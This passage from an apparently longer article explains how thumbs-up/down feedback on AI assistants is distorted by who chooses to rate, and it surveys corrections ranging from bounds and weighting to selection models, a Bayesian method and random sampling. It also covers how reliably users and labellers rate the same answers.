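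People were more likely to rate BlenderBot's bad messages, but they may also be keener to rate very good ones. *Who's in Charge?* warns that ratings of Claude may over-represent both very helpful and very harmful conversations. Online reviews also have a reputation for attracting delighted and furious customers. BlenderBot's data can't show whether this happens with assistants, because crowdworkers labelled messages only as good or bad.

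If users are more likely to rate awful or excellent answers than adequate ones, those answers will be overrepresented in the ratings. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are awful, 800 adequate and 100 excellent. Users rate 4% of the awful and excellent answers and 0.5% of the adequate ones, which produces four ratings from each group. Two thirds of the ratings then concern one fifth of the answers. These ratings would help a developer find serious faults, but the developer would learn little from them about the adequate answers, which make up most of the product. Because awful and excellent answers receive equal numbers of ratings, the share of positive ratings could be near half whether the assistant is usually adequate or always either excellent or awful.

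### When the mix of raters changes

Changes in ratings over time can be meaningful even if the level is wrong, as long as the same kinds of people rate the same kinds of conversations. Developers often hope this holds, but it fails when the mix of people or topics changes. The share of ChatGPT users with typically masculine names fell from about 80% to 48% by June 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues. Work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of the total between June 2024 and June 2025, mainly because existing users changed what they used it for. Comparing thumbs from the start and end of that year would partly reflect those changes.

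Improving the model can also change the mix of topics in the feedback. Suppose users ask an assistant equal numbers of coding and personal questions all year. The developers fix half of the coding failures that drew complaints, and most people who now get working code don't rate it. Coding's share of the feedback then falls, even though its share of the questions hasn't changed.

| | January | December |
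|---|---|---|
| Coding answers, thumbs up and down | 400 up, 600 down | 400 up, 300 down |
| Personal advice, thumbs up and down | 450 up, 50 down | 450 up, 50 down |
| Positive share of all thumbs | 57% | 71% |
| Personal advice as a share of all thumbs | 33% | 42% |

The advice conversations haven't changed, but they make up a larger share of the feedback. Suppose that one in ten of the rated advice conversations involves a user who has become too dependent on the assistant. That is 50 conversations in both months, but their share of all rated conversations rises from 3.3% to 4.2%. A researcher who has only the rated conversations could report growing dependence when the only change was that users had fewer coding failures to complain about. *Who's in Charge?* gives this as one possible reason why worrying conversations became more common in Claude's feedback data. But they also became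 more common within the riskiest topics, so a shift between topics can't be the whole explanation.

One remedy is to calculate the positive share for each topic and then combine the topics in fixed proportions that reflect all the questions users ask. Here the coding share rises from 40% to 57% and the advice share stays at 90%, so with equal weights the overall share rises from 65% to about 74%, or 9 points instead of 14. Developers should also publish the number of thumbs alongside the share, since readers could tell from a fall from 1,500 to 1,200 that something about the raters had changed. Fixed weights can't correct for a change in who rates within a topic. If experienced programmers stop rating and beginners start, the coding share could move even if the code is no better or worse.

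### Dishonest raters

Some people who press the buttons want to mislead the developer or enjoy making a chatbot misbehave. BlenderBot 3 was an early attempt by a company to learn from public feedback while filtering out such users. Xu and colleagues estimate that about 30% of participants held conversations that were toxic or tested the bot with hostile messages. For their comparisons, they counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety program flagged more than 5% of its messages.

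Users in adversarial conversations rated about 3% of the bot's messages, compared with 5% in ordinary conversations, and their approval was less informative. In ordinary conversations, crowdworkers judged 15.2% of unrated messages to be bad but only 8.3% of those with a thumbs-up, a drop of nearly half. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 23.4% and 19.1%, a drop of less than a fifth.

That gap is a reason to trust those users' ratings less, but not to discard them all. The 5% rule is also a poor test of dishonesty, because it could flag someone who sincerely discusses violence and miss a polite user who gives a thumbs-up to every false statement. Xu and colleagues trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, on the conversations, using both the users' feedback and the crowdworkers' judgements. Evaluators rated 94.4% of its responses good, against 85.3% for the original. So data from a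 public deployment with many hostile users could still improve a model, although the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the thumbs.

Low response rates give dishonest raters more influence. If an assistant gives a million answers and users rate 0.1% of them, the developer has 1,000 thumbs. Suppose each comes from a different person, and 800 are up and 200 are down. If 20 more people then press thumbs-down ten times each, the positive share falls from 80% to 67%. If the developer counted only one thumb per account, the share would fall only to about 78%, unless those 20 people opened more accounts.

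## Estimating satisfaction when few people answer

The positive share covers only the answers that users rated, but a developer usually wants a figure for all answers. The gap depends mainly on whether dissatisfied users are more likely to click than satisfied ones. Simple algebra shows how large the gap can get and why it can't be calculated from the thumbs alone.

### From true satisfaction to the dashboard

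Let *q* be the share of all answers that satisfied the user, meaning those that would get a thumbs-up if everyone rated. Satisfied users click with probability *r*. Dissatisfied users are *k* times as likely to click, where *k* is the response ratio, so they click with probability *kr*. Assume for now that everyone who clicks presses the button that matches their opinion. Out of *N* answers, the developer receives *Nqr* thumbs-up and *N*(1 − *q*)*kr* thumbs-down. The positive share *p* is the thumbs-up divided by the sum of the two, and both *N* and *r* cancel:

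*p* = *q* / (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*))

If 80% of answers satisfy users and dissatisfied users are three times as likely to click, the dashboard shows 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. Solving the same equation for *q* gives the correction:

*q* = *kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

Because *r* cancels, a low response rate doesn't by itself distort the positive share. If *k* is the same, the positive share is just as misleading when 20% of satisfied users click as when 0.1% do.

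Changes in *k* can make a worse version look better. Suppose each version of an assistant gives 100,000 answers and satisfied users click 1% of the time.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| True satisfaction (*q*) | 80% | 76% |
| Response ratio (*k*) | 3 | 2 |
| Thumbs-up | 800 | 760 |
| Thumbs-down | 600 | 480 |
| Positive share (*p*) | 57% | 61% |

Version B has the higher positive share on the dashboard although it satisfies fewer people. Dissatisfied people might be less likely to click thumbs-down because B apologises more gracefully for its mistakes, or because the developer added a form that opens after a thumbs-down. The positive share ranks versions correctly only when *k* is the same for both. Thumbs-up per answer fell by 5%, exactly in line with satisfaction. This measure tracks satisfaction only if satisfied users are as ready to click as before, but it is useful enough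 to justify displaying thumbs-up and thumbs-down per thousand answers beside the share.

The same arithmetic applies to the 71% that Microsoft reported for Bing. If satisfied testers were twice as likely to click as dissatisfied ones (*k* = 0.5), 71% corresponds to a true rate of 55%. If dissatisfied testers were three times as likely to click, it corresponds to 88%.

Few products have published enough data to estimate *k*. In BlenderBot 3's data, messages that crowdworkers considered bad were about 2.1 times as likely to get a rating as good ones. Correcting the users' 48% positive share with that ratio raises it to 66%. This is still well below the crowdworkers' 82%, because users also judged the same messages more harshly than crowdworkers did.

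### What the thumbs can prove without assumptions

Suppose a developer has version A's 800 thumbs-up and 600 thumbs-down and is unwilling to guess *k*. The other 98,600 answers have no rating. Based on the thumbs alone, true satisfaction could be anywhere from 0.8% (800 out of 100,000), if none of the unrated answers satisfied anyone, to 99.4% (99,400 out of 100,000), if all of them did.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, set out the general rule for election polls. The lower bound is the share of the whole population that responded and said yes. The upper bound adds everyone who didn't respond, so the gap between the bounds equals the share who didn't respond. More data at the same response rate doesn't narrow the gap. With 8,000 thumbs-up and 6,000 thumbs-down on a million answers, the bounds on satisfaction are 0.8% and 99.4%.

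The usual margin of error for 1,400 ratings is about 2.6 points either way, but it covers only the chance variation in a random sample. Dominitz and Manski object to pollsters' use of this margin when hardly anyone answers. In one of their examples, a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024 reported a margin of 2.8 points, although only 1,532 of the more than 113,000 voters called had responded. They propose a "total margin of error" that also allows for the largest error nonresponse could cause, and they would report the midpoint of the bounds as the best single estimate.

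For the 1,400 thumbs, the midpoint is 50.1% and the total margin is about 49 points. A product manager would have little use for this estimate on a dashboard, since any assistant with a response rate near 1% would score about 50%. But it accurately reflects how much we can conclude from the thumbs without further assumptions.

A developer can narrow the bounds by stating an assumed range for *k*. If *k* is between 1 and 5, version A's 57% implies a true rate between 57% and 87%. Anyone who thinks satisfied users are more likely to click can recalculate with a lower limit below 1.

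Knowing why users stayed silent can also narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), which applies its method to HIV prevalence in Malawi, shows that the bounds shrink if one kind of non-response is unrelated to the missing answer. Suppose a software fault hid the buttons on 60,000 of the 100,000 answers, regardless of how good they were. The developer can set those aside and calculate bounds of 2% and 98.5% for the remaining 40,000. The gain is small because more than 96% of the users who saw the buttons also stayed silent.

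### Weighting by topic

The simplest correction for unrated answers is post-stratification, the remedy described earlier for a changing mix of topics. The developer calculates the share of ratings that are positive within each topic and weights it by the topic's share of all answers, rated and unrated. This works perfectly if only the topic affects whether people click. In the example below, an assistant gives 50,000 coding answers, of which 70% satisfy the user, and 50,000 personal-advice answers, of which 90% do, so true satisfaction is 80%.

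| What affects clicking | Coding thumbs | Advice thumbs | Raw positive share | Weighted by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 700 up, 300 down | 225 up, 25 down | 74% | 80% |
| Topic, and *k* = 3 within each topic | 350 up, 450 down | 225 up, 75 down | 52% | 59% |

In the second row, within each topic, dissatisfied users are three times as likely to click as satisfied users. Weighting recovers only 7 of the missing 28 points because the thumbs within each topic are unrepresentative.

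Dominitz and Manski describe the same limit in polling. Weighting can correct for some groups answering less than others, but not for differences within a group between people who answer and people who don't. They also cite earlier research showing that conventional weighting can make the error worse when the reasons people don't respond are unknown.

### Weighting each rating by its chance of appearing

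Inverse-probability weighting goes further by giving every rating its own weight. If an answer had a 1% chance of getting a rating, it stands in for 100 similar answers. If it had a 3% chance, it stands in for about 33. The estimate is

(1/*N*) × the sum, over all rated answers, of (rating / chance of being rated)

where a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. For version A, 800 thumbs-up at 1% represent 80,000 satisfied users, and 600 thumbs-down at 3% represent 20,000 dissatisfied ones. The estimate is 80%, which is right.

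The chances that satisfied and dissatisfied users click are hard to know. Checking that the represented answers add up to 100,000, the number the assistant gave, doesn't determine them, because some pair of click rates passes this check for every value of *q* between the bounds. For example, if satisfied users click 1.6% of the time and dissatisfied users 1.2%, the 800 thumbs-up represent 50,000 answers and the 600 thumbs-down represent another 50,000. The total is again 100,000, but the estimate is now 50%.

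Statisticians have long used this method in survey sampling and in studies of cause and effect. The research closest to thumbs ratings applies it to recommender systems, which predict how people would rate films or songs. People mostly watch films they expect to like and seldom rate the others, so the missing ratings are usually the low ones. That is the opposite of a *k* above 1, but the mathematics is the same. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues showed in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) how badly raw averages can mislead. They took 100,000 real film ratings and filled in the missing ones by computer, so that every user had a rating for every film. They then revealed 5% of the ratings, favouring the high ones, and used them to compare programs that predict ratings.

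One program wrongly predicted five stars for some one-star films, and another did so for some four-star films. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, so the second program was better. But the errors calculated from the revealed ratings alone were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the first program look better. People seldom rated the one-star films, so most of the first program's mistakes were missing from the revealed ratings. Weighted estimates recovered both true errors almost exactly.

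That test gave the method the correct chances. If the chances are wrong, the weighting is wrong too. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, calls obtaining the correct chances an open research question. Recommender researchers still build on the formula. For example, *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) uses it to correct for ratings that are over- or under-represented.

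Schnabel and colleagues prove that estimates of each rating's chance of appearing can help without being perfect, as long as they are better than assuming every rating was equally likely to appear. One way to estimate the chance at each star level is to compare how common that level is among ordinary ratings and in a small random sample. The researchers had more than 300,000 Yahoo song ratings that users had chosen to give, and about 2,700 ratings of songs picked at random. Using the small set to weight the large one nearly halved the squared error of the predictions, from 1.891 to 0.989.

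Their other method needs no random sample. It predicts the chance that a person will rate an item from recorded facts such as the person's age or the type of product. On ratings of coats by 290 paid participants, it reduced the squared error from 1.202 to 1.093. A developer could do the same with topic, time of day and length of conversation, which the logs contain. This would not correct for dissatisfied users clicking more readily than satisfied users who asked about the same thing at the same time.

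Weighting also makes estimates less stable. If some answers have only a 0.05% chance of being rated, each rating they get counts for 2,000 answers, and a few stray clicks can move the result. Schnabel and colleagues suggest that it can be worth deliberately overstating very small chances, which adds some bias but reduces noise.

### Modelling the silence

A selection model describes both what people think and how that affects whether they say so, which lets it treat a missing rating as evidence. If users who love a song nearly always rate it, a song that a user hasn't rated is probably not one they love.

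In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) asked 5,400 users of Yahoo's online radio service how often they rated songs they loved, hated or felt neutral about. About 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for neutral ones. Users of AI assistants may also rate most often when they feel strongly. The listeners then rated ten songs chosen at random, and high ratings were many times rarer than among the songs they had chosen to rate.

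Comparing the two sets gave the chance that a song at each star level would be rated. Five-star songs had a 22.5% chance, sixteen times the 1.4% chance for one-star songs. Some of this difference arose because the service played listeners more of what they liked.

The researchers built these five probabilities into a model that predicted ratings. Its average error on the randomly chosen songs was 0.71 stars, compared with 1.21 for a model that ignored why listeners left songs unrated. The probabilities came from only 400 listeners, whose ratings the researchers had kept out of the test.

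The model did much worse when it had to estimate the chances, starting from the right values as a rough guide. It still beat the model that ignored missing ratings, but its estimates tended to imply, wrongly, that almost every unrated song deserved two stars, and they still fitted the data well. A selection model always produces an estimate, and without a random sample a developer can't tell from the fit whether that estimate is right.

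### A correction designed for assistants

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), both of Cisco, offer a selection model for AI assistants that doesn't need a random sample. They open with the problem described above. Each topic yields two counts, the number of ratings and the number of thumbs-up, which aren't enough to determine the three figures the developer needs: satisfaction and the click rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users.

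They get around this with a Bayesian model, which starts from a prior (a range of plausible values) and adjusts it to fit the data. They argue that a developer can set priors for how people use feedback buttons without assuming anything about how good the assistant is. In their preferred version, the priors centre on 7% for the click rate of satisfied users and 2.5 for *k*.

To test it, they needed answers whose quality they already knew. They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each prompt has four answers and OpenAI's model GPT-4 has scored each answer from 1 to 10. They counted scores of 7 or more as satisfactory, which made the true satisfaction rate 62.5%. A program grouped the prompts into 18 topics by similar wording. It couldn't place 2,442 prompts, so the researchers dropped them, leaving 10,232 of the 20,000 answers.

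They then simulated the users. Each topic got a random click rate for satisfied users between 2% and 12%, and a random *k* between 1 and a cap. The cap was 10 in the main test and 1, 3 or 30 in others. When simulated users clicked, they always pressed the button that matched the answer's GPT-4 score. The researchers compared seven ways of estimating the true rate from these clicks.

| Estimator | What it assumes about clicking | Estimate, cap of 10 | Error in points, cap of 1 | Cap of 3 | Cap of 10 | Cap of 30 |
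|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive mean | Raters represent everyone | 26% | 2.5 | 18.0 | 36.3 | 43.0 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | Only the topic matters | 38% | 0.2 | 11.8 | 24.6 | 31.2 |
| Basic | Only the topic matters, with small topics pulled towards the average | 36% | 0.8 | 13.0 | 26.1 | 32.8 |
| Enhanced | Satisfied and dissatisfied users differ, in the same way for every topic | 85% | 9.8 | 26.7 | 22.2 | 16.4 |
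| Hierarchical-Sentiment | They differ by topic, with vague priors | 30% | 10.9 | 24.1 | 33.0 | 35.9 |
| Hierarchical-Informed | They differ by topic, with the priors of 7% and 2.5 | 55% | 12.5 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 12.9 |
| Corrected-Global | One satisfaction rate and two click rates for the whole product | 37% | 8.8 | 16.6 | 25.1 | 31.4 |

Hierarchical-Informed, the preferred version, was the most accurate at every cap above 1. Morandi and Viswanathan ran the main test 50 times with new simulated clicks on the same answers. The model's 95% interval contained the true rate in all 50 runs, while the Basic model's interval never did. The preferred version's typical error was 5.3 points and its intervals were typically 40 points wide, so it could seldom have distinguished a version that satisfies 62% of users from one that satisfies 55%. The Basic model's intervals were only 6 points wide, which made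 its wrong estimates look precise.

The comparison shows that adding detail to a model doesn't solve the problem. The researchers also checked how well four of the five Bayesian models, all except Corrected-Global, predicted held-out topic counts, a common way to choose between models. The Basic and preferred versions predicted them almost equally well, although Basic's satisfaction estimate was 26 points from the truth and the preferred version's was 8. So a developer can't pick the right correction by checking which one fits the thumbs best.

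There is less support for the claim that the preferred version recovers true satisfaction in practice, because its priors are close to the simulator's settings. In the simulator, satisfied users' click rates were spread evenly from 2% to 12%, averaging 7%. The prior is centred on exactly 7%, and Morandi and Viswanathan say they calibrated it on the simulator. Knowing that average is nearly enough to work out true satisfaction without the model. With a cap of 10, about 4.4% of all answers received a thumbs-up, and dividing 4.4% by 7% gives 62%, almost exactly the true rate. The same division works just as well at caps of 3 and 30. Real developers don't know their satisfied users' true click rate.

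The prior for *k* is also close to the simulated values in the tests where the method did best. The caps overstate the bias, because *k* varied below them. With a cap of 10, half the topics should have a *k* below about 3.2, and with a cap of 30, below about 5.5. The method's two largest errors came at caps of 1 and 30, where the simulated values were furthest from 2.5. The 50 repeated runs used the same range of click rates and the same priors, so they don't test how the method would perform with the wrong priors.

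With a cap of 1, dissatisfied users were no more likely to click than satisfied ones, and the correction made the estimate worse. The preferred version of the correction was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the raw average. According to the abstract, the raw average missed by 25 to 43 points across the four caps, but the paper's results show errors of 2.5 and 18 points at the two lowest caps.

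Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that developers set the priors for their own product from the dashboard, assuming that about half of all answers are satisfactory. *k* is then thumbs-down divided by thumbs-up. Putting that *k* into the correction formula always gives 50%, so ChatGPT's 86% positive share and BlenderBot's 48% would both become 50%. Morandi and Viswanathan say this isn't circular, because the priors are loose and would cover any satisfaction rate from 30% to 70%, a range they consider wider than is reasonable for a commercial product. The estimate can move away from 50%, but the thumbs data provide little evidence to move it.

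Their own example from a real product falls outside that range. *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), a public filing for the company's own method, reports that feedback on a deployed assistant suggested a quality of 34% when the true figure was 83%. The paper describes the 83% as "recovered", so it appears to be the output of a correction and not a measurement against known quality. If the gap came only from dissatisfied users clicking more, they would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to click as satisfied users (*k* = 9.5). With the paper's central value of 2.5, the correction would turn 34% into 56%. Differences between topics could explain some of the rest, but the example is weak evidence that the method works.

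The simulated clicks are a bigger problem than the use of GPT-4 scores in place of real satisfaction. The test checks whether a method can recover a hidden figure from biased clicks, and almost any set of labels would do for that. But real users sometimes press thumbs-up on bad answers, and most assistants have response rates far below the 17% in the main test. Dropping half the data also matters, because a program can't easily group unusual requests, and an assistant may handle those differently. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that the method still needs testing on a real product with known answer quality. They also suggest changing the priors within plausible limits to see how far the estimate moves, which is useful because a large change means the data aren't enough to determine satisfaction.

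### Asking a random sample

The corrections that worked best in the recommender studies all used some ratings from a random sample, and a developer can collect such ratings too. The assistant selects answers at random and asks the user to rate each one. If it selects 1,000 of the 100,000 answers and every user replies, the estimate is accurate to within about 2.5 points. The developer would learn more about overall satisfaction from those 1,000 ratings than from the 1,400 volunteered thumbs.

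Some people will ignore the request, which widens the bounds on satisfaction. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 reply and 320 of them are satisfied. Satisfaction is 80% among those who replied, but the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 32% to 92%. If 800 reply and 640 are satisfied, the range narrows to 64% to 84%. The share who reply matters more than the number asked, so money is better spent on reminders or small payments than on a bigger sample.

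Following up with a random sample of the silent users is often cheaper than pursuing all of them. If 600 of 1,000 people didn't reply, the developer can choose 100 of the 600 at random and try hard to reach each one. Suppose all 100 eventually answer and 70 are satisfied, which suggests that about 70% of the silent users are. If 80% of the 400 who replied at first were satisfied, the estimate for the whole group is 74% (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 70%), with a margin of roughly 6 points either way. That margin is wider than it would be if everyone had replied, but the estimate no longer depends on the assumption that silent users resemble the rest.

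A developer who can't reach users can have other people judge a random sample of answers. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend a small set of these judgments as a check on their own method. This approach doesn't depend on users responding, but it measures the judges' opinions instead of the users', and BlenderBot's users and crowdworkers often disagreed about the same messages.

The random sample can also improve the ordinary thumbs, because it allows the developer to calculate *k*:

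*k* = [*q* / (1 − *q*)] / [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

If the random sample shows 80% satisfaction while the dashboard shows 57%, *k* is 3. The developer can then correct the dashboard in months with no survey. The survey should use the same wording as the buttons, or *k* will also include the effect of asking a different question. With a margin of 2.5 points on the 80%, *k* could be from about 2.6 to 3.5.

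The calculated *k* holds only while users' clicking habits stay the same. A new model, a moved button, a new follow-up form or an influx of new users could change those habits, so the developer needs a fresh random sample after each. When two versions are on trial at once, each needs its own sample. Applying version A's ratio of 3 to version B's 61% would give 83%, when the true figure is 76%.

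## Testing whether ratings repeat

Correcting for users who don't rate assumes that the ratings themselves are reliable. If users would press the other button on another day, the figures would be unreliable even if everyone rated. Researchers check for this by measuring test-retest reliability, which is how often one person gives the same answer the same rating on two occasions, and inter-rater agreement, which is how often different people give the same answer the same rating. They can rarely calculate either figure from an assistant's logs, because most users rate an answer at most once and nobody else sees it.

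### Agreement by chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which two ratings match. It can be high just because most ratings are positive. If two people each press thumbs-up on 90% of answers at random, both will press thumbs-up on 81% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9) and thumbs-down on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they will match 82% of the time. Two careful raters who press thumbs-up equally often and match on 90% of answers are therefore only 8 points above chance, out of a possible 18.

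Kappa expresses that gain as a fraction:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters match only as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always match. Here the two people matched on 90% of answers and chance would predict 82%, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. If each had pressed thumbs-up on half the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% would have given a kappa of 0.80.

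Kappa becomes erratic when nearly all the ratings are the same. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when an assistant should use what it remembers about someone, two annotators checked 400 test situations. They agreed on whether a remembered preference applied 99.25% of the time, and kappa was 0.985. When they judged whether the preference was still valid, both said yes all 400 times. Chance agreement was also 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero and kappa has no value. If one of them had said no once, they would have agreed on 399 of 400 situations and kappa would have been 0. The same problem arises when an assistant gets almost only thumbs-up, so developers should publish raw agreement and the share of positive ratings next to kappa.

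### How often a rating flips

A simple model turns self-agreement into an error rate. Assume that each user has a settled opinion of an answer but presses the wrong button with probability *e* each time they rate it. Two ratings by the same person match if neither flips or both do, so self-agreement *a* is

*a* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

and solving for *e* gives

*e* = (1 − √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

If people agree with themselves 80% of the time, *e* is about 11%.

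Flips also pull the positive share toward 50%. If a share *q* of the raters are truly satisfied, the dashboard shows *e* + *q*(1 − 2*e*). With *e* at 11%, true satisfaction of 90% appears as 81%. When a developer compares two versions, the measured difference between their positive shares is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, so the number of ratings needed to detect it grows as 1/(1 − 2*e*)².

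| Self-agreement | Flip rate (*e*) | How a true 10-point gap appears | Ratings needed, compared with no flips (shares near 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 9.5 points | 1.1 times |
| 90% | 5% | 8.9 points | 1.25 times |
| 80% | 11% | 7.7 points | 1.7 times |
| 70% | 18% | 6.3 points | 2.5 times |
| 60% | 28% | 4.5 points | 5 times |

Extra ratings make the shrunken gap easier to detect but don't restore its true size. If both versions have the same flip rate, the better one still comes out ahead, but if the rates differ, the worse one can score higher. Suppose version A satisfies 80% of users, but its answers are so long that people skim them and flip their ratings 20% of the time. Version B satisfies 75%, and people flip 5% of the time. The dashboard would show 68% for A and 72.5% for B.

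Under this model, a developer also can't use kappa to compare raters across products, because kappa depends on the share of good answers as well as on how careful the raters are. Raters who flip 5% of the time agree with themselves on 90.5% of answers. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the answers are good, but 0.49 if 94% are good.

Real ratings can also change for reasons the model leaves out, such as indifference. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), which is about checking AI judges against human ones, distinguishes rater error from cases in which a rater finds several options acceptable but has to choose one. A user who finds an answer half useful may press either button without making a mistake.

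People also change their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), participants responded to the same moral scenarios in several sessions, and 404 completed at least three. Their responses were less stable on scenarios they found harder. Models fitted to each person's decisions in each session also differed more when the sessions were further apart. Careless mistakes should be as common after a day as after a month, so some participants had probably changed their views. Mood can also shift a rating for an hour or two.

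Self-agreement can also make ratings look better than they are. People who remember their first rating may repeat it to be consistent, and someone who always approves of flattering answers has perfect test-retest reliability even if those answers serve them badly.

### Dividing up the disagreement

When two people rate the same answer differently, at least three things could be responsible, and a developer should respond differently to each.

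| Source of variation | Example | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Nearly everyone prefers the answer with the correct date | Use it, since this is the signal |
| Strictness | One user presses thumbs-up only for perfect answers | Have each person compare both versions, or assign users to versions at random |
| Taste | One user wants two sentences and another wants every detail | Report results by group, or let users choose a style |
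| Error | One user presses different buttons on two days for no lasting reason | Simplify the question or collect more ratings |

The earlier model of a rating as quality plus leniency plus noise needs one more term to cover all four:

*r*ᵢⱼₜ = *q*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ + *t*ᵢⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼₜ

Quality (*q*) and leniency (*b*) are as before, *t* is user *i*'s particular liking for answer *j*, and *ε* is the error on a given occasion. If the four terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the ratings. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) describes the same split, calling the parts "subjects", "raters", "interaction" and "error".

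Separating error from taste requires repeat ratings. The formula for the error part subtracts a person's average rating of an answer from each of their ratings of it. If they rated the answer only once, the average is that rating, so the difference is zero and all the error ends up in the taste term. A developer who collects one rating per person per answer can measure strictness, but can't tell whether two users want different things or one of them clicked carelessly.

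*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) provides figures for roughly separating taste from error in ratings, although it deals with pictures instead of chatbots. Five annotators each scored 60 images a second time. The correlation between an annotator's first and second scores was 0.788, compared with about 0.673 between different annotators' scores. Leaving aside differences in strictness, which correlations ignore, the annotators' shared view of the images accounts for about 67% of the variation in scores, taste for about 12% and error for about 21%. Error therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of the disagreement between people. Five annotators are too few to settle these proportions, but without the repeat scores, all of the disagreement could have been mistaken for taste.

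Annotators can differ widely in strictness. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) describes a round of labelling in which a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Even if the new annotator and the one at 30.0% had ranked the texts in the same order, their labels could have matched on at most about 63% of them.

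Statistical models can find some differences in taste without repeat ratings if each person rates many answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) estimates how strongly each participant responds to a given feature of an answer. Someone who keeps rating short answers above long ones is probably not doing so by accident. But this method works only for features the researchers measured, and it can't distinguish a one-off liking for a particular answer from a slip. In *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why people label texts differently, much of the variation seemed to come from individuals' reactions to particular items, not from the annotators' characteristics or the items alone. Differences in taste could explain that pattern, but in a single round of labels, errors would produce it too.

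### How often labellers agree

Developers train models on large sets of human preferences, and the people who label them often disagree. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) lists agreement rates between labellers from earlier studies: 73% to 77% for summaries, 63% for the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers, and 60% for music. The studies differ too much for a close comparison, but two labellers choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time.

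The flip model shows how many explanations a figure like 63% allows. Two people who truly agree about a pair of answers will match as often as one person matches themselves, which is *a*. Two people who truly disagree will match only if exactly one of them flips, which has a probability of 1 − *a*. If they truly agree on a share *s* of the pairs, they match on

*sa* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*)

Suppose two labellers agree on 63% of pairs. If each always repeats their own choices, they share a preference on 63%. If each agrees with themselves 80% of the time, they share a preference on 72%. If each agrees with themselves only 63% of the time, they could have identical tastes, and random errors would explain all their disagreements.

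Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diverging Preferences* that most of the disagreement between annotators is a matter of taste. They examined two datasets of paired answers, mostly to requests from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs and said whether the better answer was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer in 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between the scores as the preference. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Annotators favoured different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, after the researchers had set aside pairs on which everyone had a slight preference or none.

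To find out why, the researchers listed causes based on 100 such pairs from each dataset, then three members of their team labeled 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes. The most common was length, which they marked in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. They marked formatting in 20% and 32%, and an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%. They marked factual mistakes or broken output, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' errors.

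Their evidence doesn't rule out error, because nobody rated the pairs again. The team inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers, but two answers can differ in length without that being why people disagreed about them. Flips alone could also produce figures like these. If four annotators have identical tastes and each flips 11% of the time, all four will choose the same answer in 62% of pairs and at least one will dissent in the other 38%. That is close to the 39% in MultiPref, though the comparison is rough because its annotators could also declare a tie.

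In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other. This is better evidence that annotators differ in taste, because careless clicks should seldom produce strong preferences in both directions.

*VariErr NLI* (2024), by contrast, found that some apparent differences of opinion were mistakes. Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another in 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and explained their labels. They then checked their own labels and explanations, and each other's. The number of items with more than one label fell after they reviewed their own work and fell further after they reviewed their colleagues'. The share of mistakes is probably lower for preferences, because questions of style have right answers less often than questions of logic, but asking people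 to look again can still change how much they seem to disagree.

Broukhim and colleagues measured how reliability grows with the number of raters. They used 100 pairs of chatbot answers from PRISM, a collection of conversations that participants from many countries had with AI models. Half of their 94 paid raters read the answers and half heard them, and each rated 20 pairs on a hidden 1 to 100 scale. For text, the intraclass correlation for one rater was 0.24. This is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between answers, and the remaining 76% is strictness, taste and error combined. Averaging over *k* raters raises the figure to

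*k* × 0.24 / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.24)

which is about 0.5 for three or four raters and 0.74 for nine. Nine raters can therefore give a fairly dependable average, even though any one of them is a poor guide to the others.

Average ratings can repeat almost perfectly even when individual users' ratings don't. *LLMAdBench* (2026) measured people's preferences about where advertisements appear in AI answers. It split the data into random halves, and the overall preferences in the two halves had a reliability of 0.966 to 0.975. This shows that there were enough ratings to estimate the average preference precisely, but an individual user might still prefer something else.

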